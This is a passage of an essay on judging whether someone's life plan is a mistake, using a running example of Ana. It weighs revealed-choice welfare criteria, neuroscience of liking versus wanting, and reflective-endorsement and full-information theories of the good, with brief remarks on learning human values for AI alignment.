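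This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether Ana's plan is bad. Ana has never refused the plan itself, because she turned down shorter hours and visits, not a bakery and a life in the village. Even if we count those refusals as choices of the city over the village, she will have made the opposite choice as soon as she acts on her approval, and neither will rank above the other. Because the criterion is designed never to overrule a choice, it can't show that the one she is about to make is a mistake.

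Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude some choices, such as those a person makes when confused or manipulated. An adviser could exclude Ana's refusals because she was afraid, or her decision to go because she felt guilty. The result would depend almost entirely on which choices he excluded. Bernheim and Rangel want economists to state such judgements openly and, where they can, justify them by objective criteria.

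### Looking for a rational chooser inside

Many behavioural economists think they can say which choices are mistakes. In the approach that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, the economist works out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned without error, and treats those hypothetical choices as her real preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

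Infante and colleagues accept that this sometimes makes sense. If confusing tariffs lead a customer to pick the more expensive of two companies selling the same electricity, he has made a mistake, since nobody doubts that he prefers to pay less. But they object to extending the idea to choices where there is no such undisputed preference to judge by. They argue that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this inner agent exists.

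Their main example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit at a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his pleasure and how the fruit would affect his health. Suppose this knowledge doesn't settle which is better for him. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Removing Joe's errors therefore doesn't necessarily leave a stable preference.

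If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could invent a ranking of cake and fruit. But an economist could not discover which ranking SuperReasoner would invent, and it would be strange to say that Joe had it all along.

Infante and colleagues make a similar point about gambles. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate the independence condition for a utility function. One method of purification, designed for doctors who must choose for unconscious patients, would correct the patient's answers as if he had misjudged the probabilities. But experimenters tell people the probabilities in these problems, so it is hard to find a false belief to correct.

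Hausman replies that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge immediately afterwards. It seems uncontroversial to him that she would choose fruit instead if she were fully rational, and her other attitudes are enough to support this claim. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

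*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops Hausman's reply. It distinguishes reasoning by a correct process from having coherent attitudes, and defines purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her own. This seems to answer the objection about the inner agent, since coherence is a property of a set of attitudes and can be defined without finding a hidden process that produces it. However, the paper recognises that several coherent versions may be equally close. The woman with the sugar binges is an easy case because nearly everything about her except the binges points the same way. For Joe, one version could always prefer cake and another always prefer fruit.

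Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the same methods, which they call regularisation. A doctor may need to tidy a patient's inconsistent answers to use them in a model, just as an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes. Neither has to claim that the tidy version was the hidden truth. This fits the view that values are abstractions, but a doctor who sees her model this way can't use it to prove that the patient's own answer was wrong.

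### Addiction and weakness of will

Overruling a choice seems easiest to justify when the person is addicted. A smoker may buy a packet of cigarettes every day and also pay for a course to help him stop. Someone who saw only the cigarette purchases would conclude that he prefers smoking. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even an addiction can result from consistent, forward-looking preferences, because a person can take into account that past use makes present use more rewarding. Their model is harder to apply to a smoker who pays to restrain himself.

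Some economists explain addiction with a "hot" system that responds to cues and a "cold" one that plans ahead. Infante and colleagues are generally sceptical of such models, but think this one may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, or who have quit and now avoid reminders of the drug. These users' behaviour is evidence of a conflict, because they spend money and effort trying to prevent some of their own choices.

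The side that does the restraining isn't always right, though. Someone with anorexia may throw out food while she isn't hungry so that she can't eat it later. Most people would side with her hunger because they think she needs to eat, and they didn't learn that from her pattern of choices.

Weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement, is hard to account for if behaviour is the standard for what people prefer. If whatever a person does shows what she prefers, she never acts against her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann object that a person who fails to reach a goal she could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

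Economists often model such failures by giving extra weight to the present. Suppose a man knows a morning run will cause him 4 units of discomfort and bring 6 units of benefit the next day, and he gives half weight to anything that isn't happening now. The evening before, both the discomfort and the benefit are in the future, so the run is worth ½ × (6 − 4) = 1, and he sets his alarm. In the morning, it is worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, and he stays in bed.

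Some economists judge such a man by his long-run preferences, which means dropping the half weight. By that standard, the run is worth 2 and staying in bed was a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel argue that he may choose better in the evening, at a distance from the temptation, or in the morning, because only then does he feel what getting up is like. They conclude that the pattern of his choices can't show which is right.

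### What Ana's refusals can show

Either love of her career or fear of going home could explain Ana's fifteen years of refusals. An observer could look for a choice that would distinguish between them. Offered a good accountancy job near the village, she might well take it if she loved her career, but she would find a reason to refuse if she feared going home. Her answer would be good evidence, given the ordinary assumption that people tend to avoid what they fear.

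Even if it turned out that she was afraid, her adviser would still have to decide what the fear meant. It might have kept her from seeing her father when she wanted to, in which case her refusals were failures that the plan would correct. Or she might have had good reason to avoid a place where she was unhappy, in which case staying away was what she wanted. Both interpretations fit her fear and everything she did, but the first treats the fear as part of the planner and the second treats it as part of the reward.

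Ana's refusals can still count against her approval, because they are a reason to ask whether the adviser's description left out something that has mattered to her for years. For many other people, such refusals would also suggest a factual mistake. Someone who has backed out of every visit home may be wrong to think that she will stay in the village, and a plan that depends on her staying would then be bad by her own standards. Ana's predictions are correct, so her refusals can't reveal a mistake of that kind.

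The remaining conflict is between her long record of refusals and her recent judgement. The refusals required more sacrifice from her, but she made them one small decision at a time and may never have considered her life with her father as a whole, as she is doing now. To say that the refusals should outweigh her recent judgement, the adviser would have to claim that she was choosing well when she made them, which he can't establish by counting them.

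## Liking as measured in the brain

Ana's adviser could also try to judge the village plan by whether she would enjoy the life it leads to, without relying on her choices. By this standard of liking, a plan is bad if the person would not like living it, and the evidence comes from the brain processes that go with pleasure. The standard is appealing partly because people often pursue things that please them very little. Guilt or politeness might also change what Ana tells her adviser about nursing without making it more pleasant.

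Neuroscientists study three things under the name of reward. Pleasure is how good something feels, and motivational pull is what draws a person towards it. A comparison signal is brain activity that rises and falls with how highly someone ranks an option, and it may help them choose between options. A smoker might feel a strong pull towards a cigarette he will barely enjoy, yet choose a sandwich when he can afford only one.

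### Separating liking from wanting

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, call the pleasure of a reward "liking" and the motivation to get it "wanting". To measure liking in rats, researchers drip a solution into the rat's mouth, so that it doesn't have to seek out the taste, and film its face. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, but gape and shake their heads at bitter tastes. Human babies make similar faces. To measure wanting, researchers record how hard an animal works for food or how much it eats.

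Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems to drive wanting much more than liking, though many scientists once thought it produced pleasure. In experiments, rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, but they still lick their lips when sugar reaches their tongues. Mice with a mutation that leaves them with extra dopamine run faster towards a sweet reward than normal mice, but show no more sign of enjoying it.

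Liking depends on a few small sites that Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. One takes up about a cubic millimetre of a rat's nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain, and another lies nearby in the ventral pallidum. Injecting an opioid drug into either hotspot makes rats lick their lips much more at the taste of sugar. In most of the rest of the nucleus accumbens, the same drug makes them eat more without making them like the taste more.

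Berridge and Robinson use this division to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to reminders of it, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades. Something similar may happen to patients with Parkinson's disease who start to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that mimic dopamine. Their behaviour alone might suggest that they prefer gambling to keeping their savings. But measuring their pleasure might show that they get very little from gambling, which would be a good reason to doubt that their choices show what is good for them.

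However, facial reactions are mostly useful for studying tastes. Nobody has a comparable test for how much a person likes running a shop or living with her father.

### A craving without a pleasant memory

Berridge and Mike Robinson reported in 2013 that rats can suddenly want something they have only ever disliked. They repeatedly put a metal lever into the rats' chamber just before giving them a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to find the lever repellent. The researchers then deprived the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although intense salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Brain regions involved in wanting, including the nucleus accumbens, were unusually active.

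A simple theory of learning predicts the opposite. Suppose a rat gives the lever a value that starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards −1 each time a mouthful of salt follows. After 20 mouthfuls, the value is −(1 − 0.8²⁰), or about −0.99. The value can't change until the rat tastes salt again, so the rat should still avoid the lever. Berridge's group had proposed a different model in 2009, in which the body's current state can immediately change how strongly a cue attracts an animal.

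*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which presents the 2009 model, notes that rats short of sodium also like the taste of salt more. Their sudden wanting may therefore have correctly anticipated a pleasure they had never had, so the experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure but not from future pleasure. It is also unclear how far the result extends. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts it with a study in which thirsty rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty clearly preferred the lever. The others apparently had to learn how satisfying sugar water would be when they were thirsty.

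Dopamine's role in salt appetite is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect the appetite, although dopamine neurons responded differently to salt when the animals lacked sodium.

Liking changes with a person's condition, which makes the standard harder to apply. As Berridge explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, food tastes better to a hungry person, and warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold. An adviser who wants to know whether Ana will like baking has to specify what condition she will be in. She enjoys it now, but in the village she would often bake after a bad night with her father.

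### Signals of value in people

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 such studies, with 3,857 participants, to find activity that goes with "subjective value". Two regions stood out: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, and the front part of the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Both tended to be more active when an option or outcome was better for the participant. This was true for money and for immediate pleasures such as juice or music, and both when people considered an option and when they received it.

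Only 42% of the 200 relevant studies reported a peak within 10 millimetres of the spot in the striatum where reports of such activity clustered most densely. Other regions, such as the anterior insula, were more active for large penalties as well as large rewards, so they may respond to how much is at stake rather than how good the outcome is.

Bartra and colleagues counted one outcome as having more value than another if participants would choose it, so these findings don't necessarily locate pleasure. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* likewise says that in economics "subjective value" refers to what a person chooses, not to conscious pleasure. Bartra and colleagues found no clear difference between the regions that respond when people decide and those that respond when they get the outcome. They add that liking and wanting could still depend on differences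 too fine for their method to detect. Rats' hedonic hotspots are so small that fMRI could miss equivalents in people.

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) tried to predict choices from brain activity recorded when people weren't choosing. Two of the four researchers were Bernheim and Rangel, whose criterion for ranking options relies only on choices. If brain activity can stand in for choices, economists could use it where choice data are missing or misleading. According to TheJournal.ie (2013), participants looked at pictures of 100 snacks in a scanner, then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs. The researchers built a model from 48 of the choices and used it to predict the other two. It was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

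By the measure applied earlier to bananas, 68.2% accuracy saves only about 0.1 bit per choice. Asking people which snack they wanted would presumably predict their choices better. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model could predict people's choices, since the researchers tested it against those choices.

### Whether the brain computes values

Some neuroscientists doubt that the activity in these studies represents value at all. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not usually make choices by giving each option a value on a common scale, though they allow that it can calculate values when necessary. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), went further and considered the possibility that the brain doesn't represent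 value.

People can often choose without such a scale. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents and consider the neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. In laboratory studies, people tend to compare options one feature at a time instead of working out a total for each.

Hayden and Niv also describe a way of learning what to do without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four taps give a monkey 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The monkey tracks its average reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that beat that average. It may end up always using the third tap, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Its behavior is then perfect, but these numbers don't show that the fourth tap is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

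In one experiment, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. The experimenters then asked them to choose between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second. People tended to take the less punishing option, even though it brought only punishments and the other sometimes brought a reward. They seem to have learned which option was better within each pair, rather than how good each option was.

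In a well-known study of the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, monkeys' neurons responded weakly to a reward when it was paired with a better one and strongly to the same reward when it was paired with a worse one. The responses may reflect which reward in each pair the monkey preferred, but they might also occur because neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust to the range of rewards on offer. Other studies found responses that depended less on the alternatives.

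Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts of value, they should respond the same way to two pictures that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice as to one picture that signals 0.2 millilitres. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had tried this.

Defenders of value signals point to evidence that different goods share a scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a common currency, but it describes a finding that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, published in 2025, reviews evidence that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to the smell associated with a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The weaker response is hard to explain if the neurons only register which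 juice is coming, but it may also occur because animals pay less attention to a juice they no longer want.

Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex should show whether its activity helps produce choices, but the results conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that electrically stimulating the region can bias choices, while damaging or inactivating it has had inconsistent effects. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating one part of the region. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, defend the view in their title. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe another possibility, that the region represents the structure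 of a task and uses it to predict outcomes, including their value.

Even if Hayden and Niv are right, people still feel pleasure. Hayden and Niv say that their definition of value covers wanting but not liking. Their argument counts against the hope that a scanner could read off one total for Ana's life in the village, with baking and nursing already in the same units.

### Valence and values

Gordon Worley, who writes on AI alignment, suggested in 2020 that human values might be valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels. In his model, a person's values are the inputs that determine what her decision-making process decides. Her preferences are patterns that an observer can later find in her actions, although she can also notice them herself and let them affect her next decision. If this is right, learning a person's values requires studying how her brain produces valence.

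Steiner replied that Worley had changed levels of description without noticing. Saying that a person acts, rather than merely causes events, assumes that she could have done something else, and that assumption belongs to a model of her as an agent. Nothing at the physical level marks out one process as the one that decides. Steiner granted that the brain plausibly computes valence as a single common measure and uses it to rate most decisions and predictions, but he didn't think valence was what people mean by values. People use the word for a loose group of things that includes tastes, intentions and ideas of what is good, and an AI system meant to learn human values would have to learn those.

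Worley accepted that Steiner was probably right about where preferences belong. But he thought a description at the level of preferences wasn't enough, and that we would still need to study how neurons give rise to what we call values. He thought this partly because some preferences don't show in behaviour until the right situation comes up, so an observer might discover them earlier by studying what produces them. Rohin Shah doubted that this would be easier, since evolution produced humans and he finds humans much easier to model than evolution.

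The salt experiment gives Worley some support. The rats' past behaviour towards the lever would not have shown that they would soon want it, but someone who understood how their brains respond to a lack of sodium might have predicted this. But that person would be predicting that the rats want salt, which is a fact about them as agents. Worley's proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to find evidence about values than as an account of what they are. Steiner may also have conceded too much to Worley, because if Hayden and Niv are right, there may be no single currency that governs most decisions.

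### What a brain measure can overrule

Researchers call a brain process "liking" because it accompanies something they already accept as a sign of pleasure, such as a report, a choice or a facial reaction. Rats' facial reactions to tastes, in turn, count as evidence mainly because people make similar faces at tastes they say they enjoy, and because hunger affects the rats' reactions in much the way it affects people's enjoyment.

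Suppose a scanner's readings of whether people are enjoying themselves match what they say in 80% of trials. In the other 20%, either the scanner or the person could be wrong, and the match rate doesn't show which. If we trust the scanner when its reading contradicts what Ana says about the nursing, we do so because its readings have matched people's reports at other times. The scanner can't show that such reports are generally worthless, because they are our reason for trusting it.

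Hayden and Niv describe a similar difficulty for value. To show that certain neurons represent value and not just preference, a researcher would need a case in which the two differ, and a way to know the value in that case without inferring it from preference. They call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no outside reference point.

A defender of brain measures could compare them to thermometers. People presumably first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. They now trust a thermometer over a bather who finds a warm room chilly, because thermometer readings agree with one another and fit a theory that explains boiling, melting and much else. A measure of pleasure could come to be trusted over people's own reports in the same way, and the work on hotspots is a start. It might then show that Ana misreports how she feels on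 certain evenings because she is ashamed of disliking the nursing.

The bather can use a thermometer to check his judgment of the temperature, but not to check whether the room is too cold for him. Similarly, Ana could use a perfect measure of pleasure to learn how much she enjoys each part of her life, but she would still have to decide how much enjoyment matters.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone in it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it. If he was right, pleasure isn't all that matters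 to them.

People may refuse partly because they fear the machine will break or dislike leaving the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation by asking students to imagine that they had always been in such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half preferred to stay. Attachment to the familiar therefore seems to explain some of the resistance to the machine, but many students still wanted to leave a life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about.

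Suppose the adviser could offer Ana a machine that would simulate a life in which she happily baked and cared for her father without tiring, while her real father stayed in the village alone. By the standard of liking, this is better than the plan she has approved. She would presumably be appalled, because she wants him looked after and not just the feeling of looking after him. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, could reply that the machine would still be good for her, but it clearly wouldn't be good by her values.

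### Pleasure in Ana's plan

The standard gives mixed evidence about the real village plan, since Ana enjoys baking but dislikes the exhaustion of nursing. Suppose a measure of pleasure rated her present life at an average of 0 an hour, baking at 2 and nursing at −4. Eight hours of baking and three of nursing would total 4, so the village would be better. If her father got worse and she had to bake for seven hours and nurse for four, the total would be −2, and the city would be better. Moving one hour from baking to nursing reverses the result, and a small change in the ratings could too. The research so far gives the adviser no way to establish that an hour of nursing cancels exactly two hours of baking.

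He could use evidence about pleasure more modestly, to improve the plan. If most of Ana's misery came from the nights, a nurse three nights a week would make her life more pleasant without requiring her to give up anything she cares about.

Evidence about pleasure might also help explain her fifteen years of refusals. If she felt a strong pull to work long hours at the office but enjoyed them very little, the adviser could suspect that they were more like a compulsion than a considered preference. But people willingly do many things they don't enjoy, and nursing her father would be one of them. If a lack of pleasure were enough to discount her years at the office, it would also discount the care that she thinks, when calm, matters most.

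## What a person would endorse on reflection

Ana expects nursing her father to exhaust her, but when she is calm she still thinks that caring for him matters most. By the standard of reflective endorsement, this judgement should count for more than how much she enjoys nursing him or how often she has stayed away. A plan is bad by this standard if she would stop approving of it after thinking it through.

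"What a person would endorse on reflection" can mean two things. It can mean what Ana endorses after actually thinking it over. Her adviser could ask her to consider the plan for a month and see whether she still approved. It can also mean what an imaginary Ana would endorse if she knew far more and never got confused. Nobody can consult this imaginary Ana, and she might reach a verdict that the real Ana never will. Actual endorsement is easier to check, but after a month of thought Ana may still be making all the same errors.

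### Wanting to have a desire

In a 1971 article on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. Both are first-order desires, because they are about what to do. The addict also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own has made him do it.

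The addict wants one of his desires to determine what he does, and Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough for a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it.

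Frankfurt's account explains why a smoker can disown a craving that predicts most of what he does. But he was writing about freedom, and the account is less convincing as a test of what is good for someone. A woman with anorexia who throws out food so that she can't eat it later also has a second-order volition, since she wants her hunger not to make her eat.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is only another desire. If the addict's two first-order desires conflict, adding a third desire in favour of one of them doesn't show which one represents his real standpoint. He could have a further desire about the third, and so on indefinitely. Watson thought people usually begin by asking which course of action is worth taking, rather than which of their desires they want to act on, and he located a person's real standpoint in these judgements of worth. Ana's calm thought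 fits this description, because it is about her father rather than her desires.

Frankfurt later replied that a person can stop appealing to ever higher-order desires without being arbitrary. Someone who checks a sum may stop after the second check because she is satisfied with the answer. Similarly, a person who finds no remaining conflict about a desire has no reason to keep asking whether she wants to want it. This is a good answer for wholehearted people, but it doesn't help someone who is still divided after thinking the matter over.

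### An improved self as an adviser

People can also be wholehearted because they are ignorant. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. Full-information accounts of a person's good address such cases by appealing to what an improved version of the person would want. On the most influential version, x is good for A if and only if A, fully informed and thinking clearly, would want her actual self to want x. To be fully informed, she must know the relevant facts and grasp them vividly. To think clearly, she must reason without error and take the means to her ends.

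The definition involves two selves because what A would want if she knew everything can differ from what is good for her as she actually is. A lost hiker needs a map, but she would have no use for one if she knew everything. If the informed self were also much cleverer, she might want to spend her evenings on a mathematical problem that the actual self couldn't follow.

Peter Railton avoided this difficulty in 1986 by making the improved self an adviser. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. An informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, so he doesn't have to be thirsty himself.

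One drawback of making the improved self an adviser is that its advice may not motivate the person being advised. Loeb (1995) traces part of the appeal of full-information theories to the intuition that, roughly, what is good for a person should be able to motivate her. Lonnie may feel no desire for clear liquids, although he would presumably listen if Lonnie-Plus could explain. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that it would be irrational for me to have, so I must be able to come to have that desire rationally. What the informed self can want for me is therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to me. If village life had a charm that no description could convey to Ana today, an informed Ana might be unable to reasonably want her to desire it.

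David Lewis gave a related account in 1989. He thought that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who hates his craving desires the drug but doesn't value it. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether caring for a dying parent is a value, people would have to imagine what it is like as fully as they could.

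Railton asked what is good for one person, while Lewis asked what is a value for "us" and left open how far people's dispositions would agree. Lewis's account is also open to Watson's objection, because it gives special authority to desires about desires. But it requires less than full information, and Ana could at least begin to meet that requirement by spending a fortnight with her father.

### Knowing rival lives from the inside

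Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed self needs to know what each is like for the person living it, and a list of true sentences may not convey this. What a life is like can also depend on what the person living it doesn't know. An informed self who remembered being a sailor and a film critic couldn't experience a strict religious community as a woman who has spent all her life there does. If no single self can know all the rival lives from the inside, there is no fully informed self whose wishes could settle which is best.

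The informed self might instead live the lives one after another, but then each life would affect how she experienced the next. Or she might forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that someone who suddenly remembered so many lives would be able to judge them.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that people need particular traits to appreciate particular lives. Someone may have to be trusting to know what one life is like and wary to know what another is like, and she can't be both at once. If she acquired enough traits to understand every option, she could become so different that her actual self would have no reason to care what she thought.

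Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, people keep photographs partly because they forget. A self with perfect memory might see no point in an album, but her indifference would be a poor guide for people who forget.

Defenders can reply that few decisions require knowledge of every possible life. Ana is choosing between the city and the village, and she has lived in both. People also compare experiences they can't have at the same time, such as being a child and being a parent, by remembering one while having the other. Their memories may be inaccurate, but that doesn't mean they know nothing about which is better.

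A defender can also accept that the account won't rank every pair of lives. Suppose there are many ways to make Ana better informed, none of them perfect. If all the resulting versions of her would want the actual Ana to prefer the village, that seems a good reason to think the village is better for her. If they disagree, the account doesn't rank the two lives. This concession is sensible, and it fits the view that values are abstractions, because a summary can be accurate about clear cases without settling close ones. But it means the account helps least with close cases, which are the ones where a person most wants advice.

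### The order in which people learn

The informed selves may disagree even if they have all learned the same things. Suppose Ana reads two truthful memoirs, one by a woman who nursed her father and was glad of it, and one by a woman who regretted it. Ana gives her father's care a weight between 0 and 1, and favours the village whenever the weight is above 0.5. The weight starts at 0.5. The glad memoir moves it halfway from its current value to 1, and the regretful one moves it halfway to 0. She ends at 0.375 if she reads the glad memoir first and at 0.625 if she reads it second, so whether she favours the village depends on the order.

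If she reads the glad memoir first, w rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so she favours the city. If she reads the regretful one first, w falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so she favours the village. Even if she rereads the two books in turn forever, w ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3, and her verdict always depends on which book she read last.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, expects real reflection to be a bit like ordinary life, where chance events shape a person's values. For example, a man meets someone who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends. His values change in ways they wouldn't have if he had met somebody else. Even if an idealised version of him eventually read every book and had every experience, his final values might still depend on which came first.

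The obvious reply is that a clear thinker wouldn't be swayed by whichever book she read last. People who update their beliefs correctly reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, whatever order it comes in. For example, if one clue multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 3 and an independent clue multiplies them by 1/2, the result is 1.5 times the original odds whichever clue comes first.

But a detective's conclusion is supposed to match who committed the crime. Most defenders of full-information accounts think the informed self's response makes something good, rather than detecting a goodness that was already there, as *Against utilitarianism* explains in its summary of Sobel's argument. So they can't argue that one order of reading is a distortion because it leads away from the right answer.

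They could still appeal to what Ana herself would think. If she learned that her preference depended on which memoir she had read last, she would probably distrust it and try to consider the two together. This handles cases where the person would reject the influence, but not the case of a man who learns that he loves his home town only because he grew up there and sees nothing wrong with that.

Carlsmith also considers that different routes of reflection might converge. He doubts, for example, that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Even if they disagreed about a lot, they might share enough that he should prefer a world chosen by any of them to one he chose without reflecting further. That is a reason to defer to them where they agree, but nobody knows how much they would agree on.

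### Choosing what counts as an improvement

An account of this kind also needs a way to tell which changes make a person better placed to judge. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to provide one without relying on values. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that he defined the good as what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant information that science and logic can supply, and nobody tells her what to want.

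Velleman objects that the same fact can be represented in different ways. Ana can think of her father's condition as a probability of falling, as a photograph of him on the kitchen floor, or as the sound of him calling. All three may be accurate, but they will probably affect what she wants in different ways. The word "vividly" doesn't specify which to use, and whoever chooses will influence the result.

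*Brandt's Instrumentalism* concedes that the procedure contains hidden values, since it favours analysis and self-scrutiny over emotion and spontaneity, but argues that this much bias is acceptable because rational discussion is impossible without it. That seems a fair reply to a critic who wants to argue about the good without valuing argument. It doesn't help with Velleman's choice of representation, because someone can be committed to rational discussion and still not know whether to use the probability or the photograph.

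Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its memory. The programmers can make the robot cleverer and better informed while checking that the slot stays the same. People have no such slot, so if a person's values just are whatever a procedure of improvement produces, nobody can reject a procedure on the grounds that it changes them.

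He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it learns that it would convert her too, and that afterwards she would think the book had opened her eyes. For now, she considers it brainwashing. If the standard is what she would value after proper reflection, she has to know whether proper reflection includes reading the book.

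The problem is worse for selves who are very different from us. A version of Carlsmith with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It might tell him to fill the world with strange patterns of light instead of happy puppies, and be unable to explain why. He would agree if he had become this creature, but he can't tell whether it has discovered something wonderful or gone mad. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the ends we use to judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. An account that leaves the decision to a galaxy-sized brain may lose what made the theory attractive.

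The difficulty is easier to understand if values are abstractions. A model of Ana's values can help us estimate what she would think after two weeks in the village. But a being with a million times her memory is far outside the range where that model is valid, and there may be no fact about Ana today that determines what that being would want for her.

Carlsmith considers letting the person choose the procedure. If Ana trusts calm reflection and distrusts novels, her improved self should reflect calmly and avoid novels. But she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about the village, and her present views on reflection could also be wrong. Correcting them by asking how an improved Ana would want to reflect would be circular. He compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is whichever one the best voting procedure would select. It is also not enough that people who go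 through a procedure end up endorsing it, because sufficiently thorough brainwashing would have the same result.

The best reply may be to proceed in small steps. Ana makes one change that she already regards as an improvement, such as getting a good night's sleep, and then decides as the rested Ana what to do next. Each new version of Ana, whom the previous one had reason to trust, judges the next step. No one has to specify a perfect self in advance, and sensible people already do something similar. But many small steps can add up to a large change, and the original Ana might not trust the person she becomes.

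Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self can tell people what to value unless they choose to let it. He allows that someone may have good reasons to defer to a better-informed version of herself on many questions, but he thinks deferring is itself her decision.

### When people reconsider their choices

Researchers can't produce an ideal self, but they can ask real people to think again. The best-known experiments concern the sure-thing principle, an axiom proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. It says that if two options have the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to which one a person prefers. The gambles that many people answer inconsistently, described earlier, violate it. They are easier to compare if we imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

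| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

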